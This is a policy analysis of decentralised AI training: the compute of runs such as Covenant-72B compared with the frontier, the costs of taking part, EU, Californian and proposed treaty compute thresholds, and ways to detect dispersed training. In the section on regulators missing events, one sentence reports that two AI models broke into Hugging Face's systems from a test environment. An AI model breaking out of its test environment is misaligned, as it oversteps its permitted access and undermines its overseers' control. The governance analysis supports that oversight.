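Training many copies may still have made the run less efficient. Epoch AI's rough rule implies that a run with 17 copies needs about 1.7 times the compute of a run with one. Covenant-72B would then be about as good as a model trained on the same data with 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP in a data centre. Lidin and colleagues report that SparseLoCo did better than ordinary training on some of these tests in small experiments, so the rule could be too pessimistic for it. Training a second 72-billion-parameter model on the same text in one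 cluster would show how much efficiency was lost, if any, but would cost about as much as the original run.

The chat version gives a mixed picture. Covenant AI made it by fine-tuning the finished model on another 14.8 billion tokens, outside the network.

| | Llama-2-70B-Chat | K2-Chat | Covenant-72B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 40.7 | 45.5 | 64.7 |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 10.7 | 19.1 | 26.3 |
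| School maths (GSM8K) | 52.2 | 79.0 | 63.9 |
| Varied hard reasoning (BBH) | 63.2 | 69.8 | 55.0 |
| Long reasoning problems (MuSR) | 48.7 | 46.6 | 39.7 |

The model follows instructions much better than the two older models but does worse on both general reasoning tests. Fine-tuning can teach a model to follow instructions with fairly little compute, so the reasoning scores are probably a better guide to what the decentralised stage achieved.

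### The distance from models trained in data centres

Matching Llama-2-70B was an achievement for a group of mostly anonymous participants, but Llama 2 was not the best model even in 2023. GPT-4, released that year, scored 86% on MMLU. In *ImportAI 449*, Clark (2026) judged Covenant-72B to be a standard model that people would have been pleased with in 2023 or 2024, but which "might be a bit old fashioned in 2026".

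Open projects with data centres have also moved further ahead of decentralised runs. Marin, a research project that develops its models in public, trained a 535-billion-parameter model in 2026 with about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 5.6 times as much as Covenant-72B. Marin is a fairer comparison than the largest companies because it also aims to make AI development open. Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta released in 2024, took about 80 times as much compute as Covenant-72B.

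The gap in what the models can do is larger than the test scores suggest. Covenant AI fine-tuned its chat model only on conversations without long reasoning, and on texts of at most 8,192 tokens. *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026) describes more than 2,000 AI agents that spent two weeks rewriting a whole program in another programming language. A model that can process only a few thousand words at a time could not do such work. The agents ran on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that is weaker than the best closed models.

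Those agents belonged to Prime Intellect, the company that trained INTELLECT-1. Its engineers used another developer's model for the project, and Epoch AI describes INTELLECT-3 as a centralised run, which also suggests that the company has moved towards data centres for its best work. Prime Intellect could still return to scattered machines, and its reinforcement learning method would suit them. But its choices so far fit the view that companies with access to a cluster normally prefer to use it.

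### Larger models, much shorter runs

Several teams have since trained models with more parameters than Covenant-72B, but only briefly. Macrocosmos's Orion-100B, built on the IOTA system, has 100 billion parameters, split into 16 stages with three copies of each. Macrocosmos stopped training after about two days and 1.1 billion tokens to save money. The run used about 6.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a seven-hundredth of Covenant-72B's total. At the same speed, training on 1.1 trillion tokens would have taken nearly four years, even without pauses for synchronisation.

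Orion-100B was also a more controlled test than its description as a run over the open internet suggests. Macrocosmos rented all 48 chips, which were identical A100s in five American data centres, and no outsiders took part. Cruz plans to add mixed hardware, unreliable machines and outside participants later.

The results still suggest that a pipeline of single chips can handle a model of this size. While training, the system ran at about 65% of the speed Cruz expected from chips in one place. It spent 18% of its time synchronising, so its overall speed was closer to 53%. Cruz expects less frequent synchronisation to improve this a lot.

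Cruz also argues that the approach is cheaper, since a full copy of the model runs on 16 A100s for $20 an hour, compared with $50 for a Covenant-72B participant's eight B200s. Joining does cost less, but the B200s are about 3.6 times as fast on paper, so each operation costs about 40% more on Orion's A100s.

Chutes, another Bittensor project, tried a larger model. According to Victor, in *Bittensor This Week*, its developer Jon Durbin trained a 176-billion-parameter mixture of experts across four nodes connected by the internet. TAO Daily's *Bittensor Is About To Break Its Own AI Record Again* put the run at about 140 steps, whereas a full run takes tens or hundreds of thousands. In a later report, the project treated the run as a proof of feasibility and did its main tests on 20-billion-parameter models. Agar (2026), in *Last Week in Chutes*, describes a demonstration at that size that used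 eight rented L40S machines on two continents and a few consumer cards, and cost less than $10 an hour.

Tests like these can easily exceed Covenant-72B's parameter count, but compute is a much better measure of how far a model has been trained. By compute, Covenant-72B still appears to be the largest completed decentralised pre-training run.

### The trillion-parameter run

After Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026, Jacob Steeves rebuilt its subnet under the name Teutonic. In a message quoted in TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live*, he promised to go from Covenant's 72 billion parameters to a trillion. BlockEden.xyz reported that the run was due in May, while American regulators were reviewing a fund that would hold Bittensor's TAO token. A big success then would have been worth a lot of money to the network.

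The plan was ambitious. Training a dense trillion-parameter model on as much text as Covenant-72B would take 14 times the compute. To finish in the same 80 days, the subnet would have needed more than 4,000 H100-equivalents, compared with the roughly 300 Covenant AI had been using. A mixture-of-experts model of the same size would have needed far less compute.

There was no public sign of a result by early December 2026. In August the subnet had instead released Teutonic-I, which Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* lists at 8.6 billion parameters, despite the "10B" in the name. That is less than a hundredth of the size Steeves had promised.

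The method is still interesting because, unusually, participants train separately. Each one downloads the current best model, called the "king", and tries to improve it on their own hardware, with whatever data and methods they like. Validators then compare the new version with the king on the same text. The new version becomes king if its loss is lower by at least 0.0015, with a margin for statistical error. Between 2 June and 10 August, new versions won 203 of 2,163 comparisons.

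This approach uses the internet very little, because participants only need to download and upload whole models. But it wastes work, because nine out of ten challengers lost and nothing they had learned went into the final model. It also can't train a model too big for one participant's hardware, which would be a serious obstacle at a trillion parameters.

Teutonic-I's reported scores are surprisingly good. It averages 62.3% over 11 tests, compared with 57.6% for Covenant-72B, which has more than eight times as many parameters. Teutonic-I scores 75.3% on MMLU.

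However, nobody has independently reproduced the scores, and the model's documentation does not list the 12 datasets used in the competition or indicate whether anyone checked them for test questions. Participants could also have trained on text generated by much stronger models, since the rules did not specify what data to use. The total compute is unknown because participants worked separately. It is hard to tell whether the scores reflect a well-designed competition, a large amount of unreported compute or test questions in the training data.

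### CrowdGPT

Unlike these token-funded networks, CrowdGPT is a hobbyist project in which people lend their own computers to train a shared model. Its pseudonymous developer, Vxtzq (2026), released the first model, Crowd-v1, under a licence that lets anyone use or change it. Its hosting page recorded 712 downloads in a month, compared with 181 for Teutonic-I.

Downloads are weak evidence of quality, and CrowdGPT is far behind frontier models. But it is closer than the larger projects to the original idea of volunteer computing, in which people take part because they want the result to exist, not because they are paid.

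## How much computing power volunteers and small owners could pool

Covenant-72B used the equivalent of about 300 H100s. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A network that attracted 1% of these chips would be two thirds the size of the largest data centre at that time. Whether anyone could build such a network depends on who owns the chips, what else they could do with them and who would pay.

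### The five-year estimate

Jaime Sevilla's forecast that decentralised training will not reach the frontier this decade starts from two growth rates. Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20 times a year, while frontier runs were growing about 5 times a year. In December 2025, frontier runs were about 1,000 times larger. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of 20 ÷ 5 = 4 every year and close in about five years (4⁵ = 1,024). Epoch AI's article gives five and a half years, which would fit a starting gap of about 2,000.

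The time needed to catch up depends heavily on the growth rate. A 600,000-fold increase over five full years is only about 14-fold a year, and at that rate catching up would take about six and a half years. The first projects were also tiny, and a small experiment is much easier to scale up 20-fold than a network of data-centre servers.

The trend did not hold in 2026. If decentralised runs had grown 20-fold a year from Consilience, the largest would have reached about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by December 2026. The largest completed decentralised run is still Covenant-72B, at 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which was already under way when Epoch AI made its forecast. Our World in Data's highest current estimate for a frontier model is 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, or about 2,000 times the compute used for Covenant-72B.

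Frontier growth also looks slower than 5 times a year on these figures. In 2025 Epoch AI considered Grok 4 the largest training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the record has not doubled since. But about half the notable models in the database have no compute estimate, including many of the newest leading ones. One slow year for decentralised training is also weak evidence, because the trend is based on a few projects.

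Epoch AI also compared computing speeds, but its comparison probably understates the gap. It put Covenant AI's network at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second and a leading Microsoft data centre at 3 × 10²⁰, about 300 times faster. The Covenant figure is close to the advertised 8-bit speed of all the participants' chips, whereas the Microsoft figure is based on chips achieving 30% of their advertised speed. Covenant-72B's total training compute, spread over roughly 80 days, works out to only 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. Measured by useful computation, the data centre is more than 4,000 times faster.

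### Folding@home as a yardstick

To see how far decentralised networks could grow, Epoch AI looked at the largest volunteer project in history. Folding@home reached a peak of 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. One hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so

2.43 × 10¹⁸ × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That is similar to the compute behind GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

This calculation assumes that every chip does useful training work all the time, but chips that train over the internet are often idle. Training Pluralis-8B took 3.1 × 10²² FLOP over 40 days, 22% of the 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP its chips could have performed at their advertised speed. At the same utilisation, Folding@home's machines would perform about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, ten times the compute used to train Covenant-72B, before accounting for any efficiency lost by training many copies of the model. This estimate also makes the optimistic assumption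 that Folding@home could sustain its pandemic-era peak for 100 days.

However, home computers have improved since 2020. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective every year. If gaming cards have improved at the same rate, the same spending now buys nearly five times as much computing power, which would roughly offset the loss from idle time. So 2 × 10²⁵ may be a fair guess for a volunteer project as popular as Folding@home, although Epoch AI's method was doubtful.

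### Bitcoin as a yardstick

Bitcoin miners use specialised chips to guess the answer to a numerical puzzle, and the winners receive new coins. Epoch AI used cost figures from the mining company IREN. A capacity of 10¹⁸ guesses per second needed $18.9 million of chips and 15 megawatts of infrastructure at $750,000 per megawatt, or about $30 million in total. The whole network had 943 times that capacity, so replacing it would cost about $28 billion. Epoch AI estimates that this sum would buy roughly a one-gigawatt AI data centre, which could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is about three times the estimated training compute of GPT-6 Astra.

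Like Long's comparison with Bitcoin's power use, this one shows only how much money a decentralised network can attract. Bitcoin has advantages that a training network lacks. It pays miners automatically, and anyone can check a winning guess almost instantly, while nobody has a complete check for pre-training work that takes little computing power. Mining chips also have no other use, whereas the owner of an AI chip who joins a training network gives up whatever another customer would have paid for it.

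One AI developer's annual spending on compute is now well above the value of all the equipment that Bitcoin miners have accumulated. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI.

### Are there idle chips?

Epoch AI's remaining comparison is with the world's stock of AI chips, which it put at 15.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. A training run the size of Grok 4's would need about 100,000 of them, less than 1% of the total, for 100 days at 30% of their 8-bit speed. In *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, Emberson estimates that this stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

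Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of these chips at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The other 29% would be about 6 million H100-equivalents, but small owners hold only part of that, because it includes the data centres of xAI and specialised cloud companies. The estimates cover AI accelerators, so gaming cards would add to the total.

Epoch AI's best guess is that the five AI developers with the most compute had access to less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. Companies were already using the rest to recommend posts and adverts, generate images, run published models and do much else.

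There may still have been some spare capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculated how much text Nvidia's newest chips could generate with a large open model. Those chips could have handled all the world's AI requests at that time if the requests were short or medium in length, but probably not if all were very long. However, demand appears to be growing about 10 times a year and capacity 3.4 times, so capacity relative to demand falls by about two thirds each year.

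A volunteer network would have to compete for chips with paying buyers, who already seem to be short of them in 2026. GPU rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of the year. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026 and that customers still wanted more. Even xAI, a frontier developer, agreed to rent Anthropic its whole Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year.

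A volunteer pool could use short periods when paying customers don't want the hardware, such as a few hours at night. Training methods that tolerate machines joining and leaving make those hours usable. But the owner of a large data centre can use the same methods. Epoch AI notes that Google DeepMind and Meta have done much of the research on these methods, partly because the methods help with hardware failures and let companies reuse older chips.

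The share left for everyone else could also fall. In an illustration from Epoch AI, the two biggest AI developers together start with 20% of the world's compute. If they quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples, they will have about 80% of it within five years, which is also how long decentralised training would need to catch up.

### How soon the growth would run out

Epoch AI used Folding@home and Bitcoin to estimate that decentralised runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger, and concluded that their fast growth could therefore last three to six years. But at their growth rate of 20-fold a year, they would become 50 times larger in 1.3 years and 5,000 times larger in 2.8 years. Growth would last roughly three to six years at fourfold a year, which is how fast the gap with frontier runs was shrinking. Using that rate would make sense only if the limits on decentralised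 runs rose fivefold a year, and there is no reason to expect that of volunteers or Bitcoin.

The corrected calculation supports Sevilla's conclusion more strongly. Catching up after five years of growth at the December 2025 rates would take a run of more than 10³⁰ FLOP. Even by the Bitcoin yardstick, the largest possible run is only 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP at today's prices, and cheaper chips would raise that about fourfold in five years.

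### What it costs to take part

For people who already own gaming cards, the electricity needed to match the advertised 16-bit speed of one B200 costs about a fifth as much as renting a B200. An RTX 4090 draws up to 450 watts, so at an assumed 20 cents per kilowatt-hour it costs up to 9 cents an hour to run, or $216 for 100 days. Matching one B200 takes about 14 of these cards, which use $1.23 of electricity an hour. Cruz estimates that renting eight B200s costs $50 an hour, or $6.25 each.

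Most of that advantage disappears in practice. Pluralis's system ran at 63% of the efficiency of a centralised one, which raises the electricity cost from $1.23 to $1.95. With 10,000 machines, the penalty for training many copies multiplies that by roughly 2.5 to 6, depending on how they split the model, so the same progress as an hour on a B200 in a data centre would cost about $4.90 to $11.70. This covers only the cards' electricity and leaves out the rest of the computer, wear on the card and any payment to its owner.

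A company that owns its data centre can run it for much less than the rental price. An H100 does about six times as much arithmetic as an RTX 4090 for 1.6 times the power, so it does nearly four times as much per kilowatt-hour. If the 30% yearly improvement continues, someone who buys a card today will be competing in five years with chips that offer nearly four times as much computing per dollar.

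Memory is another limit. Kimi K2.6, which Epoch AI called the most capable open model in May 2026, has a trillion parameters. At 16 bytes per parameter, training one copy of a model that size takes 16 terabytes of memory, the full capacity of 667 gaming cards with 24 gigabytes each. Activations would take more memory, and the run would need spare machines to replace any that drop out.

The rewards have also been unreliable. Pay on Bittensor is only weakly linked to good work, and its token's price fell when Covenant AI left. Someone with a single graphics card could easily prefer the safer income from renting it out elsewhere.

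### Who would pay?

A 10²⁶ FLOP training run would take about 208 times as much compute as Covenant-72B. At the rental prices used earlier for Covenant-72B, renting the machines whose updates counted would cost about $330 million, and spare participants would bring the total to around $500 million. Startups in this field had raised a combined $145 million or so by July 2025.

Unpaid volunteers could in principle cover the cost. At the Pluralis run's 22% utilisation, 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 320,000 RTX 4090s running continuously for 100 days, again before any penalty for extra copies. Each person would be donating roughly $216 of electricity. People do give such sums to causes they care about, but Pluralis had only about 60 outside nodes at a time, and a run of this size would need thousands of times as many.

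Token networks can raise money faster, because investors who expect the token to rise in price pay for the machines. This worked for Covenant-72B. But it works only while people keep buying the token, and a run costing hundreds of millions of dollars would need far more buyers, or customers for the finished model.

Decentralised models are hard to sell when similar models are free. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that the best models with published weights had trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026. Companies trained the leading open models in data centres and gave them away. A decentralised model would need to offer something else, such as privacy or a share of ownership, or be available when companies stop publishing their weights, as Long expects.

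### Better algorithms lower the bar

Compute is only part of what makes a model capable. Developers also find better architectures, cleaner data and more effective training methods, which let them reach the same capability with fewer operations. If a new method is three times as efficient, a model that once took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train takes 10²⁶.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December 2026 by Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, gives data on how the company's models had improved. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan said most Claude models released that year, including some that set new performance records, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and credited rapid algorithmic progress for this. A decentralised project trying to match one of those models would be behind by a factor of about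 200 or less in training compute, instead of the 2,000 that separates Covenant-72B from GPT-6 Astra.

The claim covers "most" Claude models and may not include the strongest. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, suggested in replies to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models used more computing power. Nesov guessed that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that methods developed since would reduce this to about 10²⁶.

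Some of the progress comes from reinforcement learning, which suits scattered machines better than pre-training does. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pre-training loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capabilities index.

But data-centre developers benefit from better algorithms as well. If a method makes everyone's training three times as efficient, a company with 2,000 times as much compute as a decentralised project still has 2,000 times as much effective compute. The company can also keep its best methods secret. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some methods help large runs more than small ones. In Davidson's invented example, a mixture of experts improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP but by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵ FLOP. A decentralised project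 may therefore gain less from a published method than the company that developed it.

The final training run is also a small part of a leading company's work. About 19,000 H100-equivalents running at 30% of their 8-bit speed could perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, and OpenAI had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports Kaplan's view that a developer could stay at the frontier with runs below 10²⁶ FLOP. It adds that Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, with huge amounts going into experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Small owners who pooled enough chips for one such run would still have to discover, or wait for, the methods that let it reach the frontier with so little compute.

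### Catching the frontier or reaching a fixed level

The date at which decentralised projects reach a particular dangerous ability may matter more for safety than whether they ever match the best models. Nesov makes this point about Anthropic's figures, arguing that their implications for controlling AI depend on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require.

The date when a decentralised network catches up depends heavily on whether the target is a fixed ability or the frontier. Suppose a given ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today and algorithms improve threefold every year for everyone. The compute needed for that ability falls by two thirds each year, so even a network that never grows gets closer to it. The frontier moves further away from such a network, because the leading companies use the same algorithms and keep adding chips. The table starts decentralised runs at Covenant-72B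 and frontier runs at GPT-6 Astra, and assumes that frontier runs grow fivefold each year.

| Yearly growth of decentralised runs | Time to reach today's 10²⁶-FLOP ability | Time to catch the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 years | Never |
| 3.3 times, like the world's chip stock | 2.3 years | Never |
| 20 times, the earlier trend | 1.3 years | 5.5 years |

The threefold improvement is an assumption, loosely based on Nesov's guess about the gains of 2026. If training many copies makes a network six times less efficient, the times in the middle column rise to about 6.5, 3.1 and 1.7 years. Twentyfold annual growth is unlikely to last 5.5 years, so the 5.5-year figure in the last column is probably not very meaningful.

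The middle row seems the most plausible over several years, since it only requires decentralised projects to keep their present, very small share of the world's chips. On that assumption, they would match a 2026 model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in about 2029 or 2030, while falling further behind the frontier. If the four-month lag for published weights persists, people will be able to download a model that good long before then. Decentralised training would make a dangerous ability available sooner only if companies stopped publishing such models or governments prevented them from doing so.

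## Compute thresholds and the detection of dispersed training

Governments can set compute thresholds for models or for clusters. A model threshold is based on all the operations used to train the model, wherever the chips were. A cluster threshold is based on the number of chips in one place or connected to one another, whatever they are doing. The European Union and California have chosen model thresholds, while cluster thresholds appear mostly in proposals for international treaties.

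### Limits on a model's total compute

Under the European Commission's guidelines to the AI Act, a model that can generate language, images or video counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk" (Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, *Racing Towards the August 2025 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline*, 2025). Providers of these models must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The legal publisher Chambers notes that the rules cover anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, even from abroad.

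These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the first formal requests, which the Commission's AI Office sent three weeks after the new powers took effect. Just before they took effect, the office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

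California's SB 53 covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The National Law Review explains that the most demanding duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. But every covered developer must report safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

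New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier models, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports. A draft federal bill would override state rules on model development for three years, but Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) notes that nobody has formally introduced it.

Spreading out a training run does not change these duties. If anything, the count puts dispersed runs at a disadvantage, because it includes the operations they waste by training many copies of a model.

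Dispersing a training run makes its total compute harder to check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on figures from developers, with no independent technical way to verify them. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can count the parameters, but outsiders usually have to trust the developer about the number of training tokens. A public run is easier to check than a secret one because all participants can follow its progress.

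Officials can also miss serious events at companies they know well. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems from a test environment. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

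No decentralised run has yet come near the higher thresholds. If the compute used by the largest decentralised runs grows 3.3-fold a year from Covenant-72B's level, in line with the world's stock of AI chips, it will pass the European threshold in about 2029 and the Californian one in 2031.

### Who answers for a model that hundreds of people trained?

The AI Act places its duties on the "provider", the person or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. Someone who lends a graphics card to a training run does part of the development but does not release the model, and is therefore unlikely to be the provider.

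The definition works well for the runs so far. Covenant AI designed its run and published the weights, so it is the obvious provider of Covenant-72B. Pluralis's public run had 176 outside operators, but the company decided who could join, so the Commission would know whom to contact if Pluralis offered the model in the EU.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* points developers to guidelines that include examples of collaborative development. When a consortium builds a model, its coordinator is usually the provider, though the law firm Freshfields notes that the consortium itself may be the provider, depending on the case.

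A true peer-to-peer run might have no coordinator. The programmers who wrote its software may never have trained a model with it. The contributors did the training, but perhaps none of them decided to release the result, and the person who uploads the weights may have had no part in the work. The Commission could treat the whole network as the provider, but it would have to fine something with no address, bank account or turnover. It might have more success asking websites to take the model down, although this would not remove copies people had already downloaded.

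Paying contributors with a share of the model, as Pluralis plans to do, might make it clearer who is responsible. People who jointly own a model and earn money when customers use it look more like business partners than volunteers who lent a computer. No court has decided this, and a network with thousands of anonymous part-owners would still be hard to pursue.

California's law covers a person who "initiated the training", so it could apply to an organiser even if strangers supplied every chip. But a volunteer project would almost certainly earn less than $500 million a year, the threshold for the law's most demanding duties.

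Decentralised groups that improve someone else's model are even less likely to count as providers in the EU. According to Freshfields, the Commission treats those who modify a model as its provider only if they significantly change its abilities, generality or risk. It assumes such a change when the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1-405B, which took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a third is 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 26 times the compute used for Covenant-72B. If the group can't find out or estimate the original training compute, the cut-off for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP.

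This rule spares small companies a lot of paperwork when they adapt a model for their own use. It works less well for reinforcement learning, which can make a model considerably more capable with much less compute than pre-training.

### Limits on clusters

The United States had both kinds of rule under an executive order issued in 2023 and revoked in January 2025. The order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. It also required reports on computing clusters that had internal links faster than 100 gigabits per second and could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly the capacity of 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. The link-speed condition excluded machines connected by household internet.

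*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a far stricter rule in a draft treaty led by the United States and China. Countries would register every cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, which have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. They would have 120 days to find these clusters and move them into monitored buildings, and would then update the register at least every 90 days.

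Chips would count as one cluster if they were in the same place, if the links between them exceeded 25 gigabits per second in total, or if their owners had "networked [them] to perform workloads together". The last condition would cover a dispersed training run however slow its connections were.

Both of the large public runs of 2026 would have fallen under the treaty. Covenant-72B used about 300 H100-equivalents from 17 participants at a time, or nearly 18 each, so each participant's server would have had to be registered individually. Most of Pluralis's contributors brought a single graphics card, but the pool equalled about 40 H100s, so the shared-workload condition would have covered it. Officials can only apply that condition once they know the machines are working together.

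The treaty also limits the total compute used for each model. The table compares its thresholds with existing law.

| Training compute | What happens above it | Status in December 2026 | Threshold relative to Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Inspectors must approve the run in advance | Proposed treaty | 1/48 |
| 10²³ FLOP | Counts as a general-purpose model | EU guidelines | About 1/5 |
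| 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited | Proposed treaty | 2.1 times |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumed systemic risk | EU law | 21 times |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Counts as a frontier model | California law | 208 times |

Scher and colleagues chose the limit of 16 H100s partly because such a cluster would take a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. It also cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would own one. The limit is low enough to be hard to enforce. They think authorities could easily find clusters of 100,000 chips and probably those of 10,000, are unsure about 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. Their timetable therefore allows two years to find the smallest clusters.

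### Compute structuring

In compute structuring, a developer divides a training job among several cloud companies or sites to avoid a reporting requirement. The name is also used in banking, where some customers split their money into smaller sums because banks in many countries must report large cash deposits.

Synchronising less often makes dispersed training more practical, because each part of the run can proceed independently most of the time. The developer no longer needs all the chips to be in one building or come from one supplier.

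The European and Californian rules count total training compute, however a developer divides the work. Structuring, or splitting the work to stay below a threshold, therefore hides a breach of these rules without making it lawful. It is a bigger problem for rules that apply only to sites or customers above a certain size, because each part may comply on its own.

Rahman recommends countering this kind of evasion with forensic accounting, limits on cluster memory and compute, chip tracking, and whistleblowing.

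Network traffic is a weak signal of dispersed training. Machines that synchronise only rarely send much less data than they would in ordinary training, and cloud companies transfer large files for many other reasons. Kryś and colleagues think the volume of data and the addresses it goes to might still reveal a divided job, but only if rival cloud companies share their records. *The Closing Window*, by Barnett (2026), suggests asking internet providers to look for suspicious patterns, but warns that competent adversaries might defeat this. Such a search would also mean monitoring the traffic of many people who have nothing to do with AI.

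### The available defences

The table describes the other defences, which involve looking for chips, money and people. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative", and the maturity column uses these ratings where available.

| Defence | What it observes | What it needs | Maturity | Cost to privacy and ordinary users |
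|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns each chip | Serial numbers, and reports from makers, sellers and owners | Near-term | Low for data-centre chips, high if it includes gaming cards |
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Secure hardware in the chip and a network of servers | Near-term in software; tamper-resistant hardware needs research | Continuous tracking of private equipment |
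| Limits on memory and throughput | The size of unregistered clusters | Records or inspectors that can find them | Proposed, untested | Few individuals affected at 16 H100s, more at lower limits |
| Cloud customer checks | Who rents chips, and how many | Identity checks and shared records | Billing records exist; identity checks are near-term | Less anonymity and confidentiality |
| Whistleblowers | What insiders know | Legal protection and a safe channel | In use | Low, apart from false reports |
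| Inspections | What is inside a building | A right of entry and a reason to visit | Deployable now | Intrusive for the people inspected |
| Financial tracing | Purchases, rent and payments | Access to company, bank and customs records | Trade-data analysis is deployable now | Officials see private transactions |

#### Registries, location checks and meters

A register is much easier to build for new chips than for old ones. Fewer than two dozen factories made the most advanced chips in 2023, so governments could record each chip as it left the factory. But chipmakers had already sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. A register that missed 1% of them would miss 200,000, about ten times as many as a data centre would need to perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. The missing chips would have many owners, few of whom would want to train a secret model. Even so, Scher and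 colleagues are right that the number of missing chips matters more than the percentage.

Location checks use the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Several servers in different places can narrow down the location. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

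That is a very low price for a method that can show a chip has left the country. But a regulator looking into a dispersed run would want to know whether a chip in a lawful location is helping to train a prohibited model, and the method can't show that.

A meter inside the chip could count its operations. H100s already contain suitable counters, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against tampering. More secure meters still need research. Even an accurate meter would measure only one chip's work, so officials would have to add up the readings from every chip used in a run.

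#### Limits on memory

Scher and colleagues included memory in their definition of a cluster to prevent illicit distributed training. Training a large model takes a lot of memory as well as computing power, and some hardware has plenty of one but little of the other. An RTX 4090 has about a sixth of an H100's computing power but nearly a third of its memory. Roughly 96 of these cards would reach the treaty's limit on computing power, but only 54 would exceed its limit on memory.

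Hardly anyone has 54 gaming cards at home, so the extra condition would have little effect on ordinary users. It would affect university laboratories and small companies more. Barnett thinks a memory limit might be enough to stop dangerous models from being trained on small clusters. If it is not, governments could lower the permitted size, but they would then have to find many more owners and would inconvenience more people. Better methods for dividing a model between machines would increase the pressure to lower it.

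#### Checks by cloud companies

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes using cloud companies' billing records to identify their largest customers. A company would add up each customer's chip-hours and get a warning as the total approached a threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data.

Companies could also try to recognise training from the way the chips behave. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) says this is likely to be feasible for large pre-training runs. Ansari reports that one set of classifiers used signs such as power consumption and memory traffic to identify AI training correctly 95% of the time across ten types of model. The customers involved were not trying to hide anything, and accuracy falls when a run is spread over several providers.

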